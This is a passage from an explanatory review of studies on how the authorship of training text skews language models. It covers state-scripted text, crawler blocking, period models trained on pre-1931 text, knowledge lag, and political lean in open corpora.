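Countries with different levels of press freedom also differ in other ways. The six countries in the freest group are all Nordic or Baltic, and most of the least free are much poorer. Models might also write more positively in certain languages regardless of the subject. To check this, the researchers asked models about the United States and China in the same languages and generally found no similar relationship with press freedom. The pattern also held with five other measures of media freedom, and mostly held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the baseline.

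These checks make it unlikely that a general quirk of translation or tone caused the pattern, but they don't show that scripted articles did. A press that can't criticise the government may be enough to cause it. Journalists in a free country regularly publish articles criticising the government, and a model trained without such articles would be more favourable to the government even if officials had scripted none of its training text.

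The models in the paper were from 2023 and 2024, so the team repeated the audits on models available when the paper appeared in May 2026. *Model Audit* reports that all nine, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article by the researchers on the political science website Good Authority, shows that GPT-5.5 also fits the pattern across countries.

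The repetition exposed a weakness in using English as the baseline. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from a Chinese company, had one of the smallest gaps, with the Chinese answer more favourable in only 59% of comparisons, because its English answers were already strongly favourable. A small gap can therefore mean that a model is balanced in both languages or skewed in both. Waight and colleagues point out that a company could also close the gap by translating every question behind the scenes, which would leave the influence of the training text in place.

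Refusals make some of the newer figures less certain. *Cross-National Audit* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro declined to answer 33.6% of the questions about the 37 countries, compared with 2.5% for GPT-5.5. The new audits exclude these questions, whereas the original ones treated a refusal like any other answer. The results for DeepSeek therefore cover only the questions it answered, which may be the less sensitive ones.

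### Independent publishers leave the crawl

State media reach English-language corpora too. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) introduces WorldStateMedia, a collection of 118 million state media articles in 114 languages extracted from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two filtered versions of Common Crawl. The collection includes editorially independent public broadcasters, such as the BBC, and government-controlled outlets, such as Russia's RT. Its outlet labels come from State Media Monitor, a database that assesses each outlet's funding, ownership and editorial control.

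State media supplied 0.36% of pages in English crawls in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025. Over the same period, the share of those pages from controlled outlets rose from 39% to 93%. Controlled outlets therefore grew from about 0.14% to 0.18% of all English pages, while other state media fell from about 0.22% to 0.01%.

| Share of all English pages | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled state media | 0.14% | 0.18% |
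| Independent state media | 0.22% | 0.01% |

Controlled outlets make up only a slightly larger share of the English crawl than they did in 2013. Their share of the state media in the crawl rose much more, mainly because the independent broadcasters almost vanished from it.

The share of pages from controlled outlets rose in two main steps. In 2016, the number of controlled pages more than doubled, while the number of independent ones held steady. The controlled share then stayed near 60% or 65% for most of the next six years. It reached 81% in early 2024 and passed 90% in 2025, as the number of independent pages fell to a fraction of its earlier level and the number of controlled pages changed much less. Li and colleagues attribute this later rise to publishers blocking web crawlers.

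Evidence on who blocks crawlers supports this explanation. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) examined the files in which 3,668 news outlets tell crawlers what they may collect, and found that 34.2% disallowed GPTBot, the crawler OpenAI uses to gather training text. The figure was 55.4% among outlets rated high for factual reporting and 3.7% among those rated low. An outlet that lives on subscriptions or advertising has a reason to block crawlers, because it loses money if a chatbot repeats its reporting for free, while a government that wants to spread its message has a reason to let them in.

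Labels account for part of the change in the state-controlled share of WorldStateMedia. In 2025, State Media Monitor moved the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, from the independent to the controlled group, and Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year. This affects about 9 million of the 79 million English articles, including many from years when the agency was classed as independent. The relabelling changes the level of the controlled share, but the share still rises from 33% to 82% with the 2022 labels.

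The figures also leave out private newspapers, which supply most news in countries such as the United States. Nobody has calculated the controlled outlets' share of all news pages in the crawl, which would be a better measure of their influence than their share of state media. Developers who pool many years of crawls still have the older independent pages, and some may have licensed newspaper archives. The loss should therefore matter most for recent events, which the older pages don't cover.

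One state's outlets can supply far more English text than another's on a subject that involves both. WorldStateMedia contains 215,984 different English articles from Russia's controlled outlets and 4,066 from Ukraine's. Li and colleagues extracted factual statements and sorted them into 1,476 topics, more than 1,100 of which contained only Russian statements. On most topics about Crimea, Russian outlets supplied at least 95% of the statements from the two sides. Typically, Russian outlets wrote that Crimea "rejoined" Russia, while Ukrainian outlets wrote that Russia "annexed" it. The comparison excludes independent English-language reporting on Crimea, which a model will also have been trained on.

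### Languages with few other authors

Waight and colleagues predict that an institution will influence models most if it publishes a lot on a subject, repeats its key phrases, and writes in a language with little other text and few speakers abroad. WorldStateMedia shows that other text is especially scarce in Uyghur and Belarusian, where state media supply 17.8% and 7.8% of all pages in FineWeb-2, respectively.

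The Uyghur corpus has only 166,000 pages, so about 30,000 state media pages are enough to make up 17.8% of it. Of those state media pages, 58.5% come from outlets labeled as controlled, none come from outlets labeled as independent, and the rest have no label. Controlled outlets therefore wrote at least 10% of the Uyghur corpus. Of the Belarusian state media pages, 59.9% come from outlets labeled as controlled and 1.6% from outlets labeled as independent, so controlled outlets wrote at least 4.7% of the Belarusian corpus.

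State media can make up a high share of a language's text without being under government control. In Hausa the share is 7.0%, but 97% of those pages come from independent broadcasters. In Māori the share is 6.8%, and all of it is independent. These languages still depend on a few newsrooms for much of their text, so a broadcaster's choice of subjects and phrasing will shape a model even if no government interferes.

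In Chinese, the share is only 0.2%, which seems to conflict with the 1.64% in CulturaX. The two studies used different corpora and different lists of outlets. Li and colleagues also counted pages on the outlets' own websites, while Waight and colleagues counted copied wording wherever it appeared. If copying is as common in Uyghur or Belarusian as it is in Chinese, the figures for those languages are far too low as a measure of state influence.

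### Removing the text or changing the default

A developer can reduce the scripted text in a Chinese corpus by searching for the scripts' wording, as Waight and colleagues did, and removing the passages that match. This method requires an archive of the scripts, and it would also delete passages that quote the scripts critically. Nobody has trained a model from scratch on a corpus cleaned this way, so the effect on a model's answers is unknown.

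The audits suggest that part of the skew lies in which answer a model gives by default. A model that describes the Chinese political system more critically in English than in Chinese has learned both a more and a less favourable account, and the language of the prompt affects which one it gives. Post-training might bring the answers in the two languages closer without a new corpus. However, training on Chinese scripts also led to favourable answers in English, which shows that the influence can extend to what the languages share. Changing the language of the prompt would not reveal that part of the influence.

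Letting a model look up current articles does not necessarily help. Li and colleagues gave four older models articles from state media and asked them which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. Agreement with Wikipedia fell in eight of the sixteen combinations of model and source, and rose in two. When the models read articles from every country with a claim, their answers were more consistent across languages but agreed less with Wikipedia than when they read only media from the country whose language the question was in. Presenting all the official positions therefore does not replace independent reporting.

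Removing state media from the already tiny Uyghur corpus would delete almost a fifth of it and add no other authors. A developer would need writing by Uyghurs that no government had commissioned or censored, and people living under a government that does this may not be able to publish such writing safely.

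## Models trained only on old books and newspapers

A period model is the nearest thing to an experiment that replaces everyone who wrote a model's training text. Researchers train it from scratch on text published before a chosen date, by people who knew nothing of later events and never wrote for the web. Adjusting a filter or removing state media, by contrast, changes only part of the corpus. If a period model and a modern one do equally well on some task, who wrote the training text probably matters little for that task.

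### Talkie and its modern twin

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one of the largest period models. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931, the public-domain cutoff in the United States at the time. The sources are books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The developers also trained a twin model on FineWeb, a filtered web corpus. According to talkie-lm, their page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the twin has the same design and used the same amount of computation, so differences between the two models should come mainly from the text.

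Talkie and its twin scored about the same on tests of language understanding and numeracy. Talkie did worse on tests of knowledge, but many of the questions were about things nobody knew in 1930, and removing those roughly halved the gap. Models can apparently learn language and numeracy skills from very different sets of authors, while their knowledge depends much more on who wrote the text. Levine and colleagues report no comparison of the twins' opinions or values, where unrepresentative authorship would matter most.

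Some of the remaining gap could come from the tests, which modern authors wrote in modern English. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, checked this with HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most likely ending to a description of an everyday activity. They dropped questions that needed modern knowledge, then had Anthropic's Claude rewrite many of the rest in old-fashioned prose. Their period model, TypewriterLM, improved from 36.2% to 40.0%, while the modern Qwen3-4B fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. If the rewritten questions had just been harder or easier, both scores should have moved in the same direction. But Talkie's score hardly changed, so the style of the tests probably explains little of the gap between it and its twin.

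Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, reversed the comparison by testing the twins on the past. They drew 866 questions from 187 English texts published between 1831 and 1930, including diaries, trial records, textbooks and novels. For each question, they compared the probability a model gave the authentic answer with those it gave several wrong or anachronistic ones. The table shows how often the authentic answer had the highest probability.

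| Type of question | Talkie | Modern twin |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying a missing phrase or sentence | 39.5% | 18.2% |
| Writing a passage to suit a given time and author | 24.9% | 13.6% |
| Facts and reasoning of the period | 44.0% | 34.1% |

Talkie did better on all three. Models trained on modern text sometimes did worse than guessing, because they gave wrong answers in modern wording a higher probability than authentic answers in old wording. Which twin is more accurate therefore depends on whose writing supplies the correct answers.

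### Other differences between the twins

The twin models differ in more than who wrote their training text. All of talkie's text comes from scans of paper, and the software that turns scans into text makes mistakes. Levine and colleagues found that, for a given amount of computation, a model trained on scanned text reached only 30% of the performance of a model trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

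Scanning errors probably affect some authors more than others. The software handles complicated layouts badly, so a newspaper columnist is more likely to lose text than a novelist. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, checked 20 passages by hand from a corpus of Polish books and periodicals published between 1800 and 1918. Nine were beyond repair, with lines from neighbouring columns mixed together or fragments of other articles in the middle of a sentence.

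Modern text also leaks into old corpora, for instance through a later editor's introduction or a wrong date in a library catalogue. An earlier, smaller version of talkie learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the final version learned some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. TypewriterLM learned of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, and Luo and colleagues traced this leak to a journal that the catalogue had dated by its first issue.

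Little information from after the cutoff seems to have leaked into the training text. When Luo and colleagues asked the conversational version of talkie about 1,744 historical events, it gave correct information about 53.3% of those before its cutoff and 0.9% of those after it. They warn that later social values may also have leaked in, and questions about dated events can't detect those.

Post-training adds a modern influence. Levine and colleagues took talkie's first example answers from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used Claude to judge its replies and hold practice conversations with it, and after this training the smaller version wrote in the list format of modern web articles. The base version of talkie avoids this problem, so it gives better evidence of what the model learned from the old authors. But even a perfect base model's training text would differ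 from its twin's in subject matter and type of publication as well as date. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) note in *Time Machine Experiments* that no available model differs from a period model only in its cutoff.

### Who wrote the old corpora

A corpus of old books and newspapers replaces one skewed set of authors with another. A text reaches the model only if someone published it, a library kept it, and the library or a partner scanned it. One collection of digitised books from Harvard's libraries supplies 97.68% of TypewriterLM's 54 billion tokens. Luo and colleagues describe their corpus as centred on the United States and Britain, with nothing from other English-speaking regions.

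Their corpus does include some speech by people who never wrote a book, in trial records from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. The records make up 0.07% of the tokens. A developer who wanted to raise their share to 10% through reweighting would have to show the model each record about 150 times. The model would probably learn the details of those trials more than the speech of ordinary Londoners.

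Kocur's Polish corpus depends almost as heavily on one institution, since 78.6% of its text comes from the digital library of the Jagiellonian University in Kraków. About 62% of the scanned documents came from Austria-Hungary and 23% from the Russian Empire. Kocur warns that the corpus will underrepresent any region or kind of writing that the library neglected.

The skew also affects whom the texts are about. In *TIMECAPSULE*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters on mostly British texts from 1800 to 1875, of which 37% were parliamentary or legal documents. The corpus contains 218 million uses of "he", "him" and "his", about five times the 43.7 million uses of the feminine equivalents. The researchers attribute the imbalance to men's dominance of authorship and politics, although pronouns show who appears in a text rather than who wrote it.

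India is the fourth most frequently named place in the corpus, after London, England and France. It appears mainly as a territory for the British to govern, trade with, convert or fight in. The corpus contains a great deal of text about Indians but very little written by them, so a model trained on it is likely to form its concept of Indians from other people's accounts.

Grigorian and Yaghoobian left these imbalances in place, arguing that correcting them would falsify the record. This makes sense if the model is meant to represent the people who published in Victorian Britain, but it is not a guide to what most Victorians thought. Yakura and colleagues say explicitly that talking to a period model does not establish what the people of its time believed.

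Users may nevertheless treat talkie's answers as evidence of what people in the past believed. In an experiment, Yakura and colleagues had 240 people predict the moral judgments of either talkie or GPT-5.5. People commonly assume that past generations were more moral than their own, and participants who predicted talkie's judgments moved further from this belief than those who predicted GPT-5.5's. But talkie was trained on the work of published writers, whose views may have differed from those of their contemporaries.

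### Prejudice in the Polish models

Kocur trained three small models on the Polish corpus, the largest with 349 million parameters, and documented the prejudice they had learned. Given a period phrase about Jews in Galicia, one model continued it with an antisemitic stereotype and another with made-up population figures.

Because that prompt named the topic, Kocur also tested the largest model with 2,577 neutral openings. About 12% of the continuations mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group. Kocur read 32 of these, chosen at random, and judged 3 to be prejudiced. If those 32 are typical, a little over 1% of all the continuations were prejudiced, but the estimate is very uncertain because the sample is so small. Kocur tried using five modern language models as judges, but their estimates of the rate differed by a factor of more than six.

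Without the same test on a modern Polish model, nobody can tell how much of this prejudice is specific to the period. The choice of language may also have contributed to it, because a Polish corpus leaves out what Galicia's Jews wrote in Yiddish and Hebrew. Much of what the models learned about them therefore probably came from other people.

### Concepts learned from ten novelists

Historical corpora can be small enough for researchers to know every author, which makes it easier to trace a learned concept to its source. Mahran and Simbeck (2025), in *GPT and Prejudice*, trained a model on 37 novels by ten women, including Jane Austen, George Eliot and the Brontë sisters. They used sparse autoencoders, programs that represent a model's internal activity as a limited number of separate features. They labelled each of 665 short prompts with one or more of 11 concepts, such as "female", "marriage"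 or "wealth", and ran the prompts through the model to find out what each feature responded to.

Features for gender, family and marriage overlapped in every part of the model. In the last of its eight layers, marriage also had strong links to wealth and society but only weak links to love. This matches what literary scholars say about the novels, in which characters often marry for security. The most precise features were for men, while features for women had links to nearly every other major concept. Mahran and Simbeck speculate that this reflects the novels' female point of view.

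Some of these links may come from the labels. The prompt "His wife" is labeled as an example of marriage, female and male, so a feature that detects the word "wife" would connect marriage with gender in any corpus. The study also has no comparison model. A model trained on 37 novels by men from the same decades would show whether the pattern depends on the authors' sex or is common to fiction of the period.

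The training corpus is also tiny. The novels contain 7.6 million tokens, and talkie's corpus is about 34,000 times larger. The model writes sentences in the right style, but they soon stop following from one another, and most of its features match their concepts only loosely. The study demonstrates a method for inspecting what a corpus has taught a model, but does not show whether larger models organise the same concepts in this way.

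Grigorian and Yaghoobian compared their model, TimeCapsule, with a modern one, Google's BERT. The word "progress" lay close to "empire" and "dominion" in TimeCapsule, but close to "improvement" and "machine" in BERT. The difference is plausible, but the two models have different designs, and progress and empire will appear together more often in a corpus full of parliamentary papers than they did in Victorian discussion generally.

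### Modern models that imitate the past

Training a model only on text from one period is expensive, and modern models have already been trained on many old books. If a modern model has learned to distinguish how the writers of a period wrote, a prompt that names the period should make it write like them. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) used GPT-4o to continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, with prompts that gave the year and either one or twenty examples.

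Another model, trained to date prose, then estimated the year of each continuation. The researchers compared these estimates with those for genuine passages, using a measure of divergence that equals 0 when two distributions are identical. GPT-4o scored 0.310 with one example and 0.350 with twenty, and most of its prose looked like twenty-first-century writing. A small period model trained on books from 1880 to 1914 scored 0.006. GPT-4o mini, a smaller modern model, scored 0.002 after further training on about 2,000 period passages.

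Human readers were harder to fool. In a second experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o mini on about 200 answers from period books, which cost $29.50. They then showed experts four answers to the same question and asked which one was genuine. The experts chose the real passage 56% of the time, the newly trained model's answer 30%, GPT-4o's answer 10% and the original GPT-4o mini's answer 4%. Random guessing would have put each figure at about 25%. The large improvement from so little training suggests that GPT-4o mini had already learned a good deal about the period and mostly needed a different default way of answering.

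Kocur found that examples of older spelling were better than a description of the source at getting two modern Polish base models to use that spelling. Both models used a spelling that became standard after 1918 in more than 95% of the relevant words, and stating that the text came from a 1905 newspaper did not change this. After four passages in the older spelling, the share fell to 45% in one model and 77% in the other.

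More recent commercial models respond much better to a description. The Chronologic benchmark measures probabilities and also has models write free answers to questions that specify a context, such as an American encyclopedia of 1897. Claude compares each answer with authentic and faulty ones, and a separate program checks whether the style fits the date. The table gives scores out of 100. On the writing tasks, authentic answers average 90, and differences of less than 11 points may be due to chance.

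| Model | Writing tasks | Fit to the requested date |
|---|---|---|
| Talkie (conversational version) | 32.9 | 87.7 |
| GPT-4o | 26.0 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.0 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5.6 | 71.7 | 92.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.4 | 99.3 |

According to the benchmark's conversion, human readers would prefer GPT-5.6's answer to talkie's about 69% of the time. Talkie gives authentic text a higher probability than its twin does, but it is much smaller than the leading commercial models and often fails to follow complicated instructions. A capable modern model with a good prompt is now the better choice for someone who wants a single convincing answer.

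The best answers from modern models are still exaggerated. In fictional dialogue, models add "thee" and "thou" where the original authors would not have used them, and make women excessively pious. A skewed concept of the period would produce this kind of caricature, but other evidence suggests that the models' concept is more accurate than their writing. When Underwood and colleagues showed reasoning models their own weak answers beside the authentic ones, the models picked the authentic answer between 71% and 84% of the time. Models have also improved rapidly since GPT-4o, so some of the caricature will probably disappear without any new historical text.

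### Whether a prompt can recover missing authors

These results show that a prompt can bring out a period's published writing, but they are much weaker evidence about the people whom that writing underrepresents. Underwood and colleagues did look for such authors when they built Chronologic, adding works by women, a formerly enslaved man's memoir, and English-language books published in cities such as Bombay, Dublin and Tokyo.

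One question is how important the British official Thomas Macaulay was to the rise of Western education in India, according to Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist who published a history of the subject in 1922. Basu wrote that Indians had introduced Western education themselves and had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay's famous memorandum. One of the wrong answers comes from an 1882 colonial government report that credits Macaulay. A model that had merged all English writing about India into one account would have trouble with this question.

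Underwood and colleagues tested whether models use these descriptions of the author by giving GPT-5.4 each question with the description from a different question. Its score on the writing tasks fell from 68.0 to 54.3, so the model clearly uses the description. But a swapped description could change the date, the country and the type of book together. The drop therefore doesn't show that GPT-5.4 can distinguish an Indian historian from a British official of the same decade. A better test would change only the author's group and keep the date and type of book the same. The main scores also average over all kinds of author, so a model could do well overall while misrepresenting the less common ones.

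Underwood and colleagues acknowledge that a benchmark made from published writing mostly reflects the experience of an elite, and that representing a random sample of people from the streets of 1850 would require a very different one. A modern model will answer fluently when asked for the views of a farm labourer in 1850, but nobody can check whether the answer is right without enough letters, testimony or other records by labourers. Developers can scan more of the text that survives, and Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, but scanning can't recover views that were never recorded.

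### Answers that lag behind the latest text

Ordinary modern models are also skewed toward the past, and often give information that was correct a few years before their training ended. The mixture formula explains why if authors are grouped by the year in which they wrote. Suppose a football club changed its manager in 2021, and a corpus contains 700 pages that name the old manager and 300 that name the new one. Every page was correct when it was written, but the best predictor gives the old manager a probability of 70%. If 100 of the pages naming the new manager and 5 of those naming the old one mention 2022, adding that year to the question raises the new manager's probability to 95%.

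*Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) measured how far Llama 2's answers lagged behind its training data, using questions that had at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. The training data ran to September 2022, but when the prompt gave no date, the model's answers best matched the facts of 2019. Its largest version scored 17.2 out of 100 for overlap with the wording of the correct answers for 2022.

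Two corrections worked about equally well. Including the year and five examples with up-to-date answers in the prompt raised the score to 27.4. Further training on 5,000 questions with their 2022 answers raised it to 27.9, even though the test prompts no longer mentioned a date. The researchers had chosen training questions that the model could sometimes already answer correctly, and took the test questions from different Wikipedia pages. The training therefore seems to have changed which of its already learned answers the model gave, without teaching it many new facts.

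A score of 27.9 is still low, and the same kind of training worked better when the target year was 2019. Zhao and colleagues think this is because the corpus contained too little text about the most recent facts. People keep writing about a year long after it ends, so the last months before a cutoff will have less coverage than earlier ones. The lag thus came partly from a skewed default, which a prompt could correct, and partly from a shortage of text.

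Models newer than Llama 2 also have thin coverage of recent events. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 and looked for dates after which their answers suddenly got worse. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the drop came in September 2023, although the company gave July 2024 as the cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4's average score, out of 2, dropped twice, from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024, close to its stated cutoff of January 2025.

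Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such early drops may reflect separate stages of training. However, models from Google, Mistral and the Chinese company Moonshot also did worse on questions about events from February 2023 onward. That four companies' models share this date suggests a common cause, such as harder questions from then on or a change in the text available online. Claude Sonnet 4's drops are also harder to interpret because it declined to answer nearly half of the questions about the period between them, and it may have known some of the answers. All the questions came from 11 British and American news outlets, so a model could be more or less up to date on events elsewhere.

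This benchmark tests whether a model has any information about an event, whereas Zhao and colleagues tested whether a model gives an old answer when it has also learned a newer one. The two problems need different remedies. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood required action. The model relied on older, less protective American standards and did not mention that the European Union had made this level its legal limit in February 2024. They estimate that the model's training text ended in October 2023, so no prompt could have drawn the new limit from its memory. The model would have needed newer text or a web search, and they warn that even a model with access to search may fail to detect that a question depends on the date.

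## Political leaning in open corpora and in the models trained on them

Most current chatbots give left-of-centre answers to political questions. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight of them in role-played conversations, on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal), and seven scored between 19 and 39. The eighth, xAI's Grok, averaged slightly on the conservative side, but too close to zero to count as a lean. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compared models' votes on parliamentary motions with those of real parties and also found that leading models were centrist or left-leaning. A corpus written mainly by people on the left could explain this, but so could post-training, and researchers disagree about which is responsible.

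### Comparing a model with 60 groups of Americans

OpinionQA was an early and influential attempt to find out whose opinions language models give. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built it from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in Pew Research Center polls and the answers of 60 groups of Americans, such as Democrats, widowed people and people over 65. They put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and recorded the probability each model assigned to each answer letter.

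They measured how far a model was from a group with the Wasserstein distance W, the least probability that would have to move between answers to make the two sets match, multiplied by how far it moves. For a question with N ordered answers,

similarity = 1 − W ÷ (N − 1)

If everyone in a group chooses the first of four answers, "a great deal", a model that always chooses the second has a similarity of 0.67 to the group, and one that always chooses the fourth has a similarity of 0.

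The base models' opinions were closest to those of people who were politically moderate, had low incomes, and were Protestant or Catholic. OpenAI's post-trained models were closest to liberal, wealthy and well-educated people. The base model davinci scored 0.773 for similarity to conservatives and 0.774 for similarity to liberals, while the post-trained text-davinci-003 scored 0.683 and 0.721. The post-trained model scored lower for both groups because it usually gave one answer a probability above 99%, while real groups are more divided. For example, it approved of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, which exaggerates Democrats' support for him.

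Santurkar and colleagues also told the models to answer 500 contentious questions as a member of one of 22 groups. They tried three ways of giving this instruction and counted whichever worked best. Most models moved only modestly closer to the group's answers, and the groups they had matched worst were still matched less well than the others. Naming the group should have helped more if only the default answer had been skewed, so the result suggests that the models had learned a skewed concept of each group. The evidence is weak, however, because these models followed instructions poorly by current standards.

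### Answers that depend on their order

Some of these resemblances may be an artefact of the multiple-choice format. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, 2024) gave 43 models 25 questions from a US census survey and found that they tended to choose whichever answer was labelled A. In the paper's illustration, a model asked whether someone has given birth in the past year gives "yes" a probability of 88% when it is answer A and 16% when it is answer B. The average is 52%, close to chance, although most people answer no.

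When the researchers averaged over different orders of the answer choices, the base models gave nearly equal probabilities to all the choices for every question. Post-trained models varied more, but even the GPT-4 version that best matched the population gave answers closer to the census than to random choice on only 6 of the 25 questions.

A model that answers at random will still resemble some groups more than others. On a yes-or-no question, its similarity is 0.95 to a group that splits 55 to 45, but only 0.70 to a group that splits 80 to 20. In the Pew polls, low-income people, moderates, Protestants and Catholics gave the most evenly spread answers in their categories, while widowed people and people over 65 gave some of the least even. Using OpinionQA, Santurkar and colleagues found that base models matched the first four groups well and that every model matched older and widowed people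 badly. They checked that their results held when they shuffled the answers, but this can't reveal the problem, because random answers resemble evenly divided groups in any order.

OpinionQA's results for base models are therefore poor evidence about who wrote the models' training text. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that the shift towards liberals after post-training could also be an artefact, but studies using other methods have also found this shift.

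Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, had 11 models respond to 89 political statements, mostly in their own words. They used each statement in its original form, reworded, and reversed to express the opposite view. Their score is

lean = (R − L) ÷ 2

where R is the share of right-wing statements the model agrees with minus the share it disagrees with, and L is the same for left-wing statements. A model that agrees with everything scores 0, as does one that answers at random, so neither habit can pass for a political lean. Post-trained models generally scored further left than base models, although the scores often changed with the wording. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) avoids survey answers altogether by measuring how well base models predict political text.

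### Counting political documents

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) looked for political leaning in the training text itself. They chose three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, whose corpora do not overlap. They drew random samples of up to 500,000 documents from the largest corpus and about 200,000 from each of the others, leaving out mathematics, code and non-English text. For OLMo 3, they also examined two sets of post-training data. Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

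| Training text | Left | Right | Left ÷ right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (OLMo 3, pretraining) | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 (OLMo 3, late pretraining) | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2, pretraining) | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile (Pythia, pretraining) | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers (OLMo 3, post-training) | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preferred and rejected answers (OLMo 3, post-training) | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

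The researchers tested the classifier on 2,923 American news articles that people had already rated. It found 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones, and about four fifths of its political labels were correct. On 145 documents from Dolma that clearly took a side, it found 81% of those on the left and 89% of those on the right. It missed a larger share of the left-leaning text in both tests, so the true ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning text may be higher.

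However, neither test shows how often the classifier mistakes an ordinary web page for a political one. Only 39% of the news articles were neutral and the Dolma test had no neutral documents, whereas about 94% of the documents in Dolma 3 received a neutral label. If the classifier wrongly gave a political label to 2% of that corpus, those mistakes would make up about a third of all its left and right labels. The ratio would then depend partly on whether more of the mistakes were left labels or right labels.

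As a check, Ceron and colleagues matched the political documents to a list of 94 popular American news sites. Between 80% and 86% of the matching documents came from left-leaning sites, but 74 of the 94 sites (79%) were left-leaning. The check therefore shows mainly that popular news sites lean left by this measure. It provides much less evidence about whether the corpora favour some of those sites over others.

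To compare positions on particular issues, the researchers had GPT-5.4 mini judge whether documents supported or opposed eight policies. Four are policies of the left: more welfare, environmental protection, international cooperation and minority rights. The other four are policies of the right: free markets, spending cuts, stricter policing and limits on immigration. With S supporting and O opposing documents, a corpus's stance is

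stance = (S − O) ÷ (S + O)

In the RefinedWeb sample, 839 documents supported more environmental protection and 217 opposed it, which gives a stance of 0.59. In a test, about 78% of the labels GPT-5.4 mini assigned matched human labels, but the figure was 69% for policing.

All the corpora leaned left on all eight issues, and the average correlation between pretraining corpora was 0.96. They differed mainly in how far they leaned towards international cooperation and against free markets. Ceron and colleagues conclude that curation has little effect on a corpus's political direction. But the differences between these corpora come from ordinary filtering and choice of sources, so they are poor evidence of what a developer could achieve by selecting text for political balance.

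### Whether models follow their corpora

To measure the models' own stances, the researchers used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. They collected 2,160 answers to each statement, including answers to reworded, negated and reversed versions. Across seven pairs of a model and its training text, the correlation between the model's and the text's stances on the eight issues averaged 0.88. It was 0.92 for the OLMo 3 base model and Dolma 3, and 0.88 for Falcon 2 and RefinedWeb. Pythia often failed to give a valid answer, and its correlation of 0.66 could be due to chance.

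These correlations are weaker evidence of pretraining's influence than they appear. By the paper's counts, the stances of a model that took the left's side on all eight issues with equal force would correlate at 0.91 with those of RefinedWeb, slightly higher than Falcon 2's. A model could therefore have a correlation this high after learning a general left-wing lean at any stage of training, including post-training. The results for base models are better evidence that pretraining matters, because those models mostly leaned the same way before any post-training. Their stances were weak, though, and the OLMo 3 base model had no clear stance on two of the eight issues.

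In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) compare models' views with those of the public and those in training corpora on 32 US Supreme Court cases, on subjects such as abortion and voting rights. A general political lean is less likely to explain a match on individual cases. At least 1,500 Americans per case had said whether they agreed with the ruling. The researchers searched five corpora for documents about each case, had Llama 3 70B rate each document's support for the ruling, and asked eight post-trained models about the same cases.

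The answers of two OLMo models had correlations of 0.57 and 0.63 with Dolma, the corpus both were trained on, but no significant correlation with the opinions of the public or of Democrats. We would expect a correlation with Democrats' opinions if the models simply took the liberal side in every case. Three other models were exceptions to the general pattern. Llama 3 70B matched Democrats about as well as it matched a corpus similar to its own, T0 matched only the public, and BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, matched none of the corpora.

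Xu and colleagues found no significant link with OLMo's post-training data, but the two sets of that data covered only 15 and 10 of the cases. The search terms included the names of the parties to the cases, so the documents probably came mostly from lawyers, journalists and campaigners. The models may have learned legal arguments from these documents as well as political opinions. GPT-4o's answers also matched several of the corpora, though OpenAI does not publish its training data. A match therefore does not prove that a model learned its answers from that corpus.

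### Base models near the centre

Other researchers think post-training produces most of the lean. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), by David Rozado, found that most post-trained models gave left-leaning answers to political tests, while base models' answers did not lean either way on average. Rozado cautions that this result cannot settle which stage of training causes the lean.

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, gave questions from US election surveys to three base models and their post-trained versions. On the scale for the 2022 survey, strong Democrats averaged −3.06 and strong Republicans about 4.2. The post-trained versions scored around −2.75. Post-training moved Qwen 2.5 left by 3.4 points and Falcon 3 by 2.9, but Llama 3.1 by only 1.0, because its base model was already at −1.73.

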